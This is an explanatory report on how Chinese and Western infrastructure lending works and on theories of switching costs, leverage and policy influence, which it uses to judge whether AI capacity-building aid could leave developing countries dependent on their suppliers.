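# What records of infrastructure finance predict about AI capacity building and dependency

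## Development finance and AI capacity building explained

Development finance is money that governments, or institutions they own, provide for projects in other countries. It includes grants, loans and guarantees, and it pays for power stations, railways, clinics and phone networks. AI capacity building, which is much newer, is help that a government, company or international body gives a country to gain the skills, computing power, data, models and rules it needs to use and govern artificial intelligence. China, the United States, other Western donors and the United Nations now offer such help to developing countries. Critics fear that countries that accept this help will be unable to leave their supplier or will adjust their policies to please that supplier. The AI programmes are too new to show whether this will happen, so researchers have turned to the record of countries that borrowed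 from China and the West to build infrastructure.

### From request to repayment

When a government wants a railway and cannot pay for it out of taxes, it can apply to a lender, and somebody studies what the line will cost and whether it is worth building. If the lender agrees, the two sides sign a loan agreement that sets the interest rate, the maturity (the time until the last repayment) and the grace period (the time until the first repayment of the sum borrowed). Signing creates a *commitment*, a firm written promise of money. The lender pays out the money later, in *disbursements*, as the builder completes each stage of the work. Disbursing a commitment can take several years, according to the *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the standard aid statistics. The builder leaves once it has finished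 and been paid, and the government repays the loan over a decade or two. Since the government itself is usually the borrower, it owes the money even if nobody uses the railway.

### Who lends

Most Chinese development finance comes from two policy banks, state banks that lend to serve government aims. The Export-Import Bank of China (China Exim) offers export credits, which are loans that help foreign customers buy Chinese goods, and the cheap loans in China's aid programme. China Development Bank is considerably more profit-driven, according to Gonzalez-Vicente and Wang in *Chinese Development Finance in a Shifting Global Order*. State-owned commercial banks lend smaller sums for shorter periods at ordinary rates, and Sinosure, a state insurer, covers Chinese companies against the risks of projects abroad. China has had a separate aid agency since 2018, but the projects are overseen by the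 Ministry of Commerce, whose main goal is to help Chinese business expand. Gonzalez-Vicente and Wang describe real rivalry among these bodies, which is a reason to be cautious about explaining a loan by what "China" wanted.

Member governments own the World Bank, which sets its loan terms by the borrowing country's income. Countries with an annual income below $1,135 per person borrow on cheap terms, those above $4,496 borrow on ordinary terms, and those in between can use a mixture. Regional banks such as the Asian Development Bank work in a similar way. Western aid agencies mostly give grants and pay for advisers and training. This aid is shrinking. Yuan's *China's rise as a global actor in international development finance* reports that the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in mid-2025, and that eight of the ten largest Western donors had already cut their budgets in 2024. Export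 credit agencies finance or insure sales by their own country's firms. Development finance institutions, such as the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation, lend to private companies, buy shares in them or provide guarantees, and expect the money back.

### Aid, other official flows, ties and conditions

Official development assistance (ODA) is the technical name for aid. A loan has to pass two tests to count, which the OECD's *Official development assistance* sets out. Its main objective must be the welfare and economic development of the recipient, and it must be generous enough. The measure of generosity is the *grant element*, the share of the loan that amounts to a gift:

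grant element = (sum lent − present value of all repayments) ÷ sum lent

In present value terms, a dollar due in ten years counts for less than a dollar due today. The OECD discounts future payments at 9 per cent a year for the poorest countries, 7 per cent for lower-middle-income countries and 6 per cent for upper-middle-income countries. The thresholds for those groups are 45, 15 and 10 per cent respectively.

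*Aiding Transparency* (Hubbard 2007) reports the terms of twelve cheap loans from China Exim, which ran for 15.5 years on average at 2.85 per cent interest, with grace periods of three to seven years. A fifteen-year loan at that rate, with equal yearly repayments starting in year five, has a grant element of about 38 per cent in one of the poorest countries, which is too low to count as aid. In a lower-middle-income country the same loan has a grant element of about 28 per cent, which is well above the lower threshold there. Under the rule that applied up to 2017 (a 25 per cent threshold and a 10 per cent discount rate), its grant element would have been about 43 per cent, and it would have counted as aid in both countries. Anyone comparing Chinese "aid" totals from two sources should first check which rule each one used.

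Other official flows (OOF) are official money that fails either test, such as loans at near-market rates and commercial export credits. The line between aid and OOF is blurry in Chinese practice. China Exim issues both aid loans and "preferential export buyer's credits", and *The Aid-Contracting Nexus* (Zhang 2020) points out that one department handles both, at similarly low rates. The aid loans are in yuan and are subsidized from the aid budget, while the credits are in dollars and Beijing does not count them as aid. A single dam or pipeline may be financed with both.

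Two further terms describe restrictions that any kind of finance can carry. *Tied finance* restricts where the borrower spends the money. Sinosure generally wants Chinese goods and services to make up at least 60 per cent of a contract it covers, and until recently 70 per cent was more typical, according to an undated note by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Western export credit agencies also exist to sell their own country's goods. *Conditionality* restricts what the government does. In the 1990s the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund commonly lent on condition that borrowers privatise state firms, open their markets and hold down spending. Chinese lenders generally make no such policy demands, but they often tie the money. The difference matters for dependence because tied finance leaves the borrower with one country's equipment, while conditionality affects its policy directly.

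### Who chooses the builder

Western donors and the multilateral banks normally treat study, loan and construction as separate jobs. The World Bank divides an operation into six stages: initiation, preparation, assessment, negotiation and approval, implementation, and evaluation. Ambreen (2026), a project officer in the Asian Development Bank's Pakistan office, explains that the bank's feasibility and design work comes before the loan and procurement comes after it. The World Bank (2026) tells prospective bidders that the borrowing government seeks and compares offers, then awards and manages the contract, while bank staff review its decisions beforehand and afterwards. This process is slow, but it has the advantage that the lender judges whether a project is worth building before anyone normally knows which firm will profit from building it.

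Many Chinese projects run the other way round. The industry's name for the package is EPC+F: engineering, procurement and construction, plus financing. A Chinese contractor offers to build the project and to bring the loan with it. The Chinese government has encouraged this since 2003, when it told contractors to compete abroad by "bringing in financial resources". Formally the borrower is the host government, but Zhang, working from Chinese policy documents, yearbooks and trade journals, shows that the contractor drives the process, down to coordinating between the two governments and submitting the loan request. Hubbard reconstructed the official steps for an aid loan from the bank's own website:

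1. The borrowing government applies to China Exim.
2. The bank evaluates the application and reports to the Ministry of Commerce.
3. The two governments sign a framework agreement.
4. The borrowing government and the bank sign a loan agreement for the particular project.
5. The Chinese contractor invoices the local agency in charge.
6. The agency sends the invoice and a progress report to its government.
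7. The government asks the bank to pay.
8. The bank pays the contractor.
9. The government repays the bank, with interest and fees.

The cash in step 8 goes from a Chinese bank to a Chinese firm, and the borrower receives a finished project and a debt. Eritrea financed its phone network this way in 2006. The framework agreement, for 166 million renminbi (a little over 20 million dollars), came in April, and the final agreement in July. According to the Chinese announcement, the project would raise phone subscriptions from 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of the population and increase China's exports of telecoms equipment.

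The package appeals to governments in a hurry, especially because Western lenders had moved away from infrastructure, which made up less than 30 per cent of World Bank lending by the early 2000s. But contractors have reason to oversell projects, since they earn their money from construction and carry little of the risk if a port then stands empty. The banks are poorly placed to check, since at the time of Zhang's study China Exim had five branches abroad and China Development Bank ten. Contractors also often win the work without a rigorous tender. Zhang concludes that the system is mercantilist, meaning that it exists to maximise exports, and that this explains bad projects better than a plot to trap borrowers in debt. Her sources are stronger evidence of the policy's purpose than of the motives behind any single deal.

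Since about 2015, Chinese officials and firms have promoted a different model, in which the contractor also invests in the project and helps to run it. *From Contractors to Investors* (Zhang 2023) shows that the change has been slow, using Nigeria's $1.5 billion Lekki Port as an example. China Harbour Engineering Company took a stake in the port after the original developer failed to raise money from European and Nigerian banks. The company had almost no experience of running ports, so a French shipping group took 80 per cent of the operating company. The change matters for dependence because a contractor that invests in a project and helps to run it stays for decades instead of leaving when construction ends.

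### What AI capacity building consists of

*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the United Nations Secretary-General, describes the minimum a country needs as skills, computing power, data and models, together with a national strategy and international cooperation. If the last two are grouped as advice on rules, there are five components. They differ a good deal in what the country keeps if the provider withdraws.

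| Component | What a provider supplies | What stays if the provider leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Courses and scholarships for engineers, officials and teachers | The knowledge, unless the graduates emigrate or know only one company's tools |
| Computing power | Data centres and chips, or rented time on machines elsewhere (the cloud) | Owned machines, until they need parts; nothing of a cloud account |
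| Data | Help in collecting and storing data, for example in local languages | The data, if the country holds its own copy |
| Models | Access to a company's model, or an open-weight model that anyone can download | A downloaded copy; nothing if the model ran on the provider's servers |
| Advice on rules | Help with strategies, laws, testing and technical standards | The rules, including any that favour the provider's products |

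The last row may matter most, because an outside adviser in a country with no national AI strategy may be helping to draft its first. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states had no such strategy, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries.

Among providers, China has the most explicit government programme, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out in the *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024). Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports that a July 2026 plan covering computing power, talent, standards and governance widened the programme. The United States relies more on exports of its companies' chips, cloud services and models. UN agencies, including the UN Development Programme, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, help with training, national assessments and strategies, while development banks,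 other Western donors and private foundations fund projects.

Much of what China offers falls under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. It began with phone networks and with fibre and undersea cables, and since 2023 it has moved towards AI governance, technical standards and training. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes it in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* as a loose framework more than a single programme. Beijing sets broad priorities, and firms sometimes put the label on commercial projects they had already begun, so any count of "Digital Silk Road projects" is imprecise. DFRLab also argues that customers could become dependent because firms sell networks, cloud services, applications and governance frameworks as a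 bundle. Each layer a country adopts makes it more convenient to buy the next from the same source and more expensive to change supplier. The lab writes for democracies that want to compete with China. Its account of the incentives is plausible, but only prices and actual attempts to leave can show how dependent customers are.

### Two kinds of dependence

*Technical dependence* exists when replacing a supplier would cost so much that the supplier gains power over price, upgrades or access. This *switching cost* includes new equipment, retraining, data the buyer cannot move and interrupted services. Good evidence of dependence would be a customer that stayed after its supplier raised prices, even though a rival had offered to serve it for less, or a government that tried to change suppliers and gave up because of the cost. A ministry's use of two suppliers side by side is evidence against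 dependence. A high market share proves little either way, since a popular supplier may be easy to replace.

*Policy dependence* is a state in which a government makes different choices than it would without the provider's money or technology. Nobody can observe what the same government would have done without the money, so evidence has to come from comparisons that show a change of policy after the finance, either between similar governments of which only some received it or where it rose for reasons unrelated to the recipient's politics. A borrower voting with its lender is not enough evidence, because the two may have agreed before the loan. Chinese finance, as Yuan observes, goes disproportionately to strategic partners and traditional friends, which already agreed with Beijing.

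A country that imports all its phones but could buy another brand next year is an ordinary customer and does not depend on its supplier. Debt distress, when a borrower cannot meet its repayments, is also distinct from dependency. A government can fall behind on the loan for a road that any firm could repair, or owe nothing and still be unable to run its tax office without one company's cloud. The two overlap when a borrower in trouble needs favours from its creditor. Much AI help arrives as free training or cheap access, so the debate about Chinese "debt traps" is less relevant to it than one might expect. The UN Secretary-General's warning that countries without AI capacity risk "becoming merely consumers" of technology designed elsewhere concerns the loss of a local industry, which refusing all outside help would make more likely.

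### Why old loans might say something about AI

The simplest reason to look at infrastructure finance is that it has a much longer record than AI capacity building. China Exim has made aid loans since the mid-1990s, and researchers have traced more than 2 trillion dollars in Chinese lending and grants from 2000 to 2023. A fifteen-year loan signed in 2005 has already reached the end of its term, through changes of government and at least one global crisis. China held its first AI capacity-building workshop in 2024, so the programme is younger than the shortest grace period in Hubbard's sample.

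Some of the institutions involved in earlier infrastructure deals are also involved in AI deals. The Digital Silk Road links technology firms with the same policy banks that financed ports and power stations. Huawei, the most prominent private Chinese company in telecoms infrastructure abroad, worked on state-financed networks long before it sold AI.

The comparison between infrastructure and AI is still loose. A bridge keeps standing without its builder's support, and it does not become obsolete in six months. Telecoms projects are the closest match, because a phone network needs software, spare parts and trained engineers from its maker for as long as it runs.

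## Theories of how finance creates or fails to create dependence

When a buyer's phone network needs new software from its maker every year, the maker has some power over the buyer. Economists and political scientists have different theories about how much power this is and how long it lasts. Some expect a funder's influence to end with the last payment, while others expect it to begin around then.

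### Switching costs

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, attributes the cost of switching suppliers to investments that a customer has made in its current supplier and would have to repeat with a new one. To switch providers, a ministry that keeps its tax records on one company's cloud would have to move the records, rewrite the programs that use them and retrain its staff.

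This cost limits how much the seller can overcharge. Suppose a buyer will need a service for n more years. If it stays, it pays the incumbent's price n times. If it leaves, it pays the rival's price n times and the switching cost S once. It should leave when

n × (incumbent's price − rival's price) > S

so an incumbent that wants to keep the customer can charge at most S/n a year more than the rival.

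In an invented example, a ministry has five years left (n = 5) and would spend 12 million dollars to change supplier (S = 12 million). A rival offers the service for 10 million a year. S/n is 2.4 million, so the incumbent can charge up to 12.4 million a year. At 12 million a year, staying costs the ministry an extra 10 million over the five years, less than the cost of switching. At 13 million, it costs an extra 15 million, so the ministry should switch.

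Now suppose the ministry has downloaded an open-weight model and pays a firm to run it. Replacing the model would cost 0.5 million (also invented), mostly for testing the new one and adjusting the programs around it, so the firm can charge only 0.1 million a year more than its rivals. But if the model runs inside the cloud that holds the tax records, the ministry can replace the model for 0.5 million and still have to pay 12 million to leave the cloud.

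The total overcharge cannot exceed the switching cost, S, however long the period. In practice, though, the decision depends on how far ahead the person making it looks. A minister who expects to be gone in two years compares 6 million of overcharging with 12 million of switching costs and stays at a price of 13 million, even though the country would do better to leave. The overcharge also doesn't have to be in money. The supplier could let its service slip, or its home government could ask for a favour. The buyer should accept either as long as the loss is less than S, so technical dependence can turn into policy dependence.

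The inequality leaves out interest and assumes that a rival exists, that its service is as good, and that its price will hold. It extends a two-period model from Farrell and Klemperer's 2006 economics survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*. In that model, two identical firms compete for one customer, and whichever wins the first sale can later charge the rival's price plus S. Both firms know this in advance, so they compete the first price down to exactly S below cost. The customer gets a bargain and then a "ripoff", and over the two periods pays what it would have paid with no switching cost.

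A cheap first offer can therefore be fair compensation for high prices later. Farrell and Klemperer think the low and high prices seldom offset each other so neatly, and that on balance switching costs probably raise prices. Governments face a further difficulty because one set of ministers gets the low price and a later set pays the high one. Sellers can also raise switching costs on purpose. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other firms' blades would not fit.

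The evidence is less developed than the theory. The study closest to government technology in Farrell and Klemperer found that American federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to return to their existing vendor, even after the researcher allowed for other reasons to prefer it. Another study estimated the cost of changing banks in Norway at about 4 per cent of the customer's loan. Both studies assume that buyers do not look ahead, whereas the theory is largely about buyers and sellers who do.

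The lock-in theory would be weakened if suppliers charged captive customers no more than new ones. Government contracts are a good place to check, because the difference between the two prices is clearest where sellers negotiate each deal individually. DFRLab reports that Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia commonly list at 20 to 40 per cent below American ones. These low opening prices do not prove the theory, because they could reflect subsidies or lower costs rather than a plan to raise prices later.

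### The power to cut off supply

The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) on the idea that a government may be willing to lose a customer that a firm would want to keep. He had in mind the influence that Nazi Germany gained over the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe by buying their exports.

Any government can stop its trade with another country, which hurts both sides but seldom equally. If a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods are one per cent of the neighbour's imports, a break would be a disaster for the small country and only a nuisance for its neighbour. Hirschman reasoned that the large country's influence grows with how much the small one gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to find other markets. Exporters who live off the trade also lobby their own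 government to stay on good terms with the large country. The large country may never have to threaten to stop the trade.

In Hirschman's case, the buyer faces switching costs without choosing when to leave. A ministry that plans its exit can run the old and new systems side by side for a year. If the supplier's government cuts it off overnight, the ministry pays the same 12 million and has no tax system until the replacement is running. A country that is safe from overcharging can therefore still be exposed to a cut-off.

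In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his earlier account as incomplete because it treated dependence as a fixed condition. He argued that the small country focuses on the relationship much more than the large one does, so it may work harder to escape dependence than the large country works to maintain it. If he was right, heavy dependence should sometimes shrink without outside help. His original account would fail if countries with very lopsided trade regularly defied their main partner and suffered little for it.

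International finance had largely collapsed when Hirschman was writing, as a column on interest.co.nz points out, and it has since become a major field for this kind of pressure. But his theory needs some care when applied to loans, because a lender that has paid out a loan can withhold only future loans, while the maker of a phone network can still cut off software and spare parts.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, move the argument from pairs of countries to networks. (This is the political scientist Henry Farrell, not the economist of the switching-cost survey.) They observe that networks tend to concentrate. Newcomers prefer to join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they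 call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank was developing. It had about 500 users in 1977 and about 11,000, in more than 200 countries, by 2016. The banks had built a hub that governments could use, and in 2012 European sanctions forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. By contrast, American agencies collected a great deal of data from American internet companies, but the government lacked the legal institutions to make those companies cut foreigners off.

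So a government needs both a hub and the laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman name two further limits. This kind of coercion is difficult in markets with many sellers and no hub, such as oil. Countries also stay in a network only while the benefits exceed the costs, so each use of coercion encourages others to build alternatives. When the United States cut off the Chinese firm ZTE from its suppliers, Beijing appears to have become much more serious about making its own chips.

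Both of their cases are about American power, and they describe China as only "increasingly" able to do the same. Still, the theory distinguishes quite sharply between the components of AI help. A closed model that runs on the provider's servers works like a hub, since every question a ministry sends passes through machines under another government's law. An open-weight model on the ministry's own computers does not, although those computers may come from one of very few makers. A finished railway is not a hub, so the record of railway loans cannot test this theory. A fair test would be an attempted cut-off by a government that controlled the hub and had the legal power to use it that way. If the target carried on with little disruption, the theory would have failed.

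### Aid as payment for policy

A funder might be able to buy influence without supplying any technology. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) models aid as a deal between two leaders who both want to stay in office. The recipient's leader makes a policy concession, such as a vote, a military base or access to a market, and receives money to keep supporters happy.

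The price of a policy concession depends on how many supporters the recipient's leader needs. Suppose that a concession annoys every citizen as much as losing 10 dollars would (an invented figure). A dictator who relies on 10,000 officers and officials can compensate them all with 100,000 dollars. A president who relies on four million voters would need 40 million dollars. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009) therefore conclude in *A Political Economy of Aid* that leaders with small coalitions sell policy more readily. The leaders of the donor and the recipient both gain from the deal, as do the donor's citizens on the whole, but the recipient's citizens lose.

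The influence should therefore stop when the money does. The concession hurts the recipient's leader politically every year, and last year's money has already gone to supporters, so the leader has no reason to maintain the concession once the payments end. Influence may last longer if the concession is hard to reverse or the leader keeps cooperating in the hope of another payment. With a loan, the borrower receives money for the first few years and then repays it over a decade or two, so the lender's influence should peak between the promise and the last disbursement and decline once repayment begins. The lender might regain some influence by offering new loans or easier terms to a borrower in trouble.

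A deal also needs a credible threat to stop paying. *Buying Influence*, a working paper on a University of Rochester website, argues that aid achieves a donor's goals only if its conditions are credible, and that pro-development conditions are weak when the donor has commercial reasons to give. The same logic should apply to political conditions. A bank whose purpose is to help its country's contractors win work will struggle to make a credible threat to withhold that work. If Zhang is right that Chinese project lending is mercantilist, it should buy less influence over policy than its size suggests.

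China fits the model awkwardly in another way. In the 2007 version, the most likely donors are leaders who themselves depend on a large coalition, which describes the United States better than China. The model also gives little reason to expect much influence from training courses, because they leave a leader with almost nothing to distribute, whereas a data centre contract provides more. The theory would be much weaker if governments kept making burdensome, easily reversed concessions for years after the money had stopped, with no prospect of more.

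### Funders with opposed aims

Recipients often have more than one funder. Steinwand (2024), in *Shifting political influence?*, treats this as a "common agency" problem, in which one agent serves several parties who want different things. If one funder greatly outweighs the rest, it should have influence over a range of issues. If Chinese and Western money are roughly equal and the two sides want opposite votes, their influence cancels out, and the recipient is freer to do what it would have done anyway. The size of a Chinese loan therefore reveals little about China's influence unless one knows who else is lending. Which funder has the most influence can also change. Steinwand finds that countries heavily in debt to China move away from Chinese positions at the United Nations when they default, presumably because they then need Western help.

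The theory that competition between funders protects recipients from dependence is probably the most hopeful one for them, and the easiest to overstate. Two funders give a government bargaining power only if each could replace the other. A country with a Chinese phone network and an American cloud has two suppliers but may still be unable to leave either. Competition helps most before the contract is signed, when a government can play one offer against the other. After that, a second funder can help it leave the first only by covering the cost of switching. Funders also have reason to avoid countries where another is already paying, because their money buys less influence there.

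If the theory is right, countries with evenly balanced funders should get better terms than similar countries with one dominant funder, and their policies should change less. The theory would be wrong if these countries instead made concessions to both funders.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, reached the opposite conclusion from the dependence theorists. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), he described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company opens a mine, it can demand low taxes because it could invest in another country instead. Once it has spent the money, it cannot move the mine. The government can then raise taxes, rewrite the contract or nationalise the mine, so a deal that initially looked generous to the company loses its value over time.

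A lender is in a similar position. While a government is asking for a dam, the lender decides whether to fund it. Once the dam is producing electricity, the government has the dam and the lender has only a loan contract. Lenders know this and write their contracts to protect themselves. But according to the theory, the recipient is weakest before it has received anything, which is the opposite of the usual worry about dependence.

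When a government pays yearly for a service, bargaining power depends on which side has invested more that it would lose by ending the relationship. A government that stops paying for a dam still has a working dam, but one that stops paying for a cloud service loses the service. A yearly contract also lets the customer leave at the end of the year without abandoning anything it has bought, which favours the customer if it can switch providers easily. But a provider that serves a country from data centres built for many customers has invested little there, while the customer may have invested a lot in moving records and training staff. In that case, power shifts to the provider over time.

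Most AI projects would fall between the mine and the subscription. A state that has borrowed to build a data centre controls the building and the machines, as Vernon would expect, but the chips age and the software needs updates. A downloaded open-weight model is much more like the mine, because its maker cannot take it back and can only decline to offer the next version on the same terms.

Vernon's theory best fits finished assets that a government can run without the builder, so it would fail if governments won no better terms even on those. A phone network is a harder case for the theory, and if host governments regularly won better terms there too, that would count against switching-cost theory.

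### Bundled digital systems

Kenton Thibaut's February 2026 DFRLab brief on the Digital Silk Road is the most developed attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Thibaut argues that each layer of a bundle makes the supplier harder to leave. She puts telecoms networks at the bottom of this "tech stack", then cloud and data centres, then platforms such as smart-city systems, and finally the accompanying standards, compliance tools and policy templates. A government that already has the network finds it easier to buy the matching cloud, because the parts work together, one tender covers several purchases, and engineers don't have to interrupt service to connect two makers' systems.

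Huawei in Africa is the natural example of how infrastructure can create dependence. By 2021 it had built about half of the continent's 3G networks and about 70 per cent of its 4G networks, according to DFRLab, and it now offers "AI-in-a-box" products that run on the infrastructure it has already installed. Technical standards also add to dependence, because a government that builds its systems to Chinese specifications raises the cost of replacing them. By the end of 2023, China had concluded 108 agreements on technical standards with 65 national, regional and international bodies.

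Suppose the invented ministry's 12 million consists of 6 million for the network, 4 million for the cloud and 2 million for the applications. If the layers connect through open standards, the ministry can move its cloud alone for 4 million, so the cloud supplier can overcharge by at most 0.8 million a year. If the cloud works only with the same maker's network and applications, the ministry has to replace everything to get a better cloud. The most that the supplier can overcharge on the whole system is still 2.4 million a year. But a rival that makes an excellent cloud and no phone masts cannot compete, and if few firms can offer all three layers, the incumbent will also have a higher price to beat. So bundling does harm mainly by shutting out specialists, and only if the interfaces are closed.

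Thibaut counts China's open-weight models among the things that make the stack attractive. That may well be true, but they are also the layer that a customer can replace most cheaply. They would not add to the lock-in unless, for example, the customer had adapted them to one maker's chips. Proprietary systems have an advantage, though, because, as Klemperer notes, the sole owner of a technology has a reason to discount and promote it, while an open technology may have nobody with such a reason. Chinese firms that give models away and earn money from the cloud services that run them may have found a way round this.

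Thibaut acknowledges complaints about surveillance and secrecy, debts that poor countries may struggle to repay, projects that suit local conditions badly, and recipients' growing awareness of the risks of long-term dependence. Some governments have reconsidered Chinese suppliers on security grounds, and India has banned a number of Chinese apps. If governments notice the danger and act on it, as Hirschman came to expect, the layers do not simply accumulate. Thibaut also admits that Chinese finance for AI is hard to quantify separately, because firms often supply AI inside larger digital packages. The evidence in the brief consists mainly of deals, prices and market shares, so it is better evidence that Chinese firms try to sell the whole stack than that customers cannot get out of it.

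### Where the theories disagree

The later evidence can help to choose between these theories where they expect different things:

- If funders buy influence, a country's policies should drift back once the money stops. If influence comes from switching costs, it should last for as long as the equipment is in use, even with no new loans.
- If Vernon is right, governments should win better terms after a project is finished. Switching-cost theory agrees about roads and dams, but expects the opposite for phone networks and cloud services.
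- If leaders sell policy to pay their supporters, finance should move autocracies more than democracies. Switching costs give no reason to expect a difference, since a democracy's software is just as hard to replace.
- When a second funder arrives, the competing-funders theory implies more freedom across the board. If switching costs are high, the government should get better terms on new purchases and go on overpaying for old ones.
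- If bundling works as Thibaut argues, countries with Chinese networks and clouds should stay with Chinese models even when a rival's are better or cheaper. If the cost of replacing the model is all that counts, they should change models freely.
- In a political quarrel, Hirschman's original theory leads one to expect that the stronger government will interrupt supply, or that the weaker one will give way to prevent it. If commerce drives the relationship, the firms should keep serving any customer that pays.

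## What the lending databases record

A researcher testing whether a country's policies revert after funding ends has to know when the funding started and stopped and who else was providing money. Western governments report their lending to a common system, so these facts are fairly easy to find. China does not, and the fullest account of its lending comes from one university research group that reconstructs the loans from publicly available information.

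### The Western reporting system

Donor countries in the OECD's Development Assistance Committee (DAC) report their grants and loans to the Creditor Reporting System database. They label each one as aid or other official flows and state the grant element of each loan. Lenders also keep their own records, and the World Bank's cover its operations in countries at every income level. Borrowing governments provide a partial check because they separately report their debts to the World Bank.

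*Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the OECD does not ask its members about official money for high-income countries, because it expected private capital to serve them. The OECD's records therefore omit the loans that Germany's KfW IPEX-Bank has made for fibre-optic projects in Finland, Spain and Poland. They also omit commercial sales made without government finance, such as an American company's sale of cloud services to an African ministry.

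### How AidData reconstructs Chinese lending

China reports none of its aid projects to the OECD, and the loan-by-loan data that it shares with the World Bank and the IMF are confidential. AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, has worked around this since 2013 with a method it calls Tracking Underreported Financial Flows. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers search country by country for signs of a Chinese loan or grant. In the early versions they started from news reports, then turned to Chinese embassy websites, recipient governments' records and scholars' case studies. AidData first called this "media-based" data collection and dropped the name because news was only the starting point.
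2. They collect documents about each project. Wooley (2025), in *China's massive overseas lending portfolio shifts course*, lists loan contracts, borrowers' annual reports and bond prospectuses, host governments' debt records, parliamentary reports, IMF reports, Chinese banks' annual reports and correspondence with finance ministries.
3. They combine the documents into one record, which gives the lender, the borrower, the amount and whatever terms and dates they could find. Each record includes a short history of the project, on average 269 words long.
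4. They separate firm commitments from everything else. The latest dataset has about 3,400 additional records for cancelled or suspended projects, pledges that never became commitments, and umbrella agreements that cover several later loans. Counting an umbrella agreement as well as the loans under it would count the same money twice.
5. They note both the country where the project is and the country where the borrower is registered, because a shell company in one country may borrow for a power plant in another.
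6. They classify the money by the OECD's rules as aid or other official flows. If the terms are unknown, it goes into a residual category called "vague". Money for countries too rich to receive aid has a category of its own.
7. They publish the sources behind every record, so that anyone can check them.

Sixteen full-time researchers and 126 part-time assistants worked for three years on the latest version. Records have about seven sources on average, and 88 per cent have at least one official source.

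The amounts are better documented than the terms. Of 11,542 loan commitments, AidData found the maturity for 75 per cent, the interest rate for 47 per cent and the grace period for only 22 per cent. The dataset has an exact completion date for about 17,800 of roughly 30,000 projects. *Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* (2026), which uses an earlier version, dates projects by their start year because the Chinese records so often lacked an end date. The missing dates make Vernon's obsolescing bargain harder to test. The headline totals record commitments, so a loan signed in 2015 and paid out until 2020 counts entirely towards 2015.

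### How far to trust the totals

AidData's estimates of Chinese lending are much higher than other estimates. According to Parks and colleagues, the economist Sebastian Horn and his co-authors estimated in 2019 that China had lent $536 billion between 2000 and 2017. The IMF and the World Bank called this a "significant overestimation". The World Bank's figures at the time showed about $200 billion of Chinese lending to government borrowers. By 2022, senior officials at both institutions had acknowledged that major databases had missed a substantial share of the debts developing countries owed to China and other newer lenders. AidData now puts the total for the same period at $1.51 trillion.

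Much of the difference comes from scope. AidData counts loans from state-owned commercial banks, state-owned companies and China's central bank, as well as loans to private firms and rich countries. The lower estimates mostly cover a few lenders, often only the two policy banks, and mainly government borrowers in poorer countries. AidData's total is the better guide to how much money the Chinese state can direct abroad, but measuring what African finance ministries owe to China requires a narrower figure.

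The dataset has also grown with each version. Version 1.0, from 2017, recorded $354 billion for 2000 to 2014. Version 2.0, from 2021, recorded $843 billion for 2000 to 2017, and version 3.0, from 2023, recorded $1.34 trillion for 2000 to 2021. Academic studies often use old versions for years, so two studies of the same countries can disagree simply because one used data on more loans.

Finding the loans is also getting harder. Parks and colleagues report that the average number of official sources per record fell by 62 per cent between 2010 and 2023. Nearly a third of the lending portfolio now comes from bank branches and company affiliates outside mainland China. About a fifth of the portfolio, $354 billion, went to borrowers registered in a different country from the project. Standard loans fell from 51 per cent of lending in 2014 to 7 per cent in 2023, as lenders moved to arrangements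 that official documents describe in less detail. Some of the decline in sources may be because documents on recent loans have had less time to surface. Either way, the totals for recent years are more likely to be too low than too high. A data centre financed through an offshore company would be among the hardest projects to find.

### What the November 2025 dataset shows

AidData's latest dataset covers just over 30,000 projects and activities financed by Chinese loans and grants from 2000 to 2023, worth $2.2 trillion in 2023 dollars. AidData searched 217 countries and territories and found a Chinese loan or grant in 200 of them, and a loan in 179. Loans make up 97 per cent of the money.

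Between 2014 and 2023, China lent $249 billion for infrastructure in countries participating in the Belt and Road Initiative, only about 20 per cent of its overseas lending in that decade. That figure includes projects in richer participants, such as Italy and Saudi Arabia, so the share that went to Belt and Road infrastructure in the developing world is smaller. Infrastructure projects have fallen from 75 per cent of China's lending to less than 25 per cent, and credit that keeps borrowers supplied with cash has grown in their place.

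The lending has also moved towards richer countries. In 2000, low-income and lower-middle-income countries received 88 per cent of it. By 2023 they received 24 per cent, and the rest went to upper-middle-income and high-income countries. Some of this shift happened because borrowers grew richer. Chile, for example, became a high-income country in 2017, so any later loans to it count as loans to a high-income country.

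Much of China's lending to rich countries helps Chinese companies buy foreign firms, and these purchases have become concentrated in technology. In 2015 Beijing adopted Made in China 2025, a plan for self-sufficiency in ten high-tech industries. Since then, among its loans for foreign acquisitions, the share going to sectors such as semiconductors, robotics and biotechnology has risen from 46 to 88 per cent. The purchases matter to the sellers' governments, but they reveal little about a country that borrows to build its phone network.

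The United States is the largest recipient of Chinese state credit, with more than $200 billion. According to Wooley, American borrowers have included Amazon, Boeing and Disney. Few people would say that Disney's credit line from a Chinese bank makes the United States dependent on China, since Disney could borrow elsewhere and needs nothing else from the bank.

More than half of the 11,542 loan commitments were shares in syndicated loans, in which several banks each provide part of the sum. A Chinese bank that supplies a fraction of such a loan probably has less power over the borrower than one that finances a whole railway.

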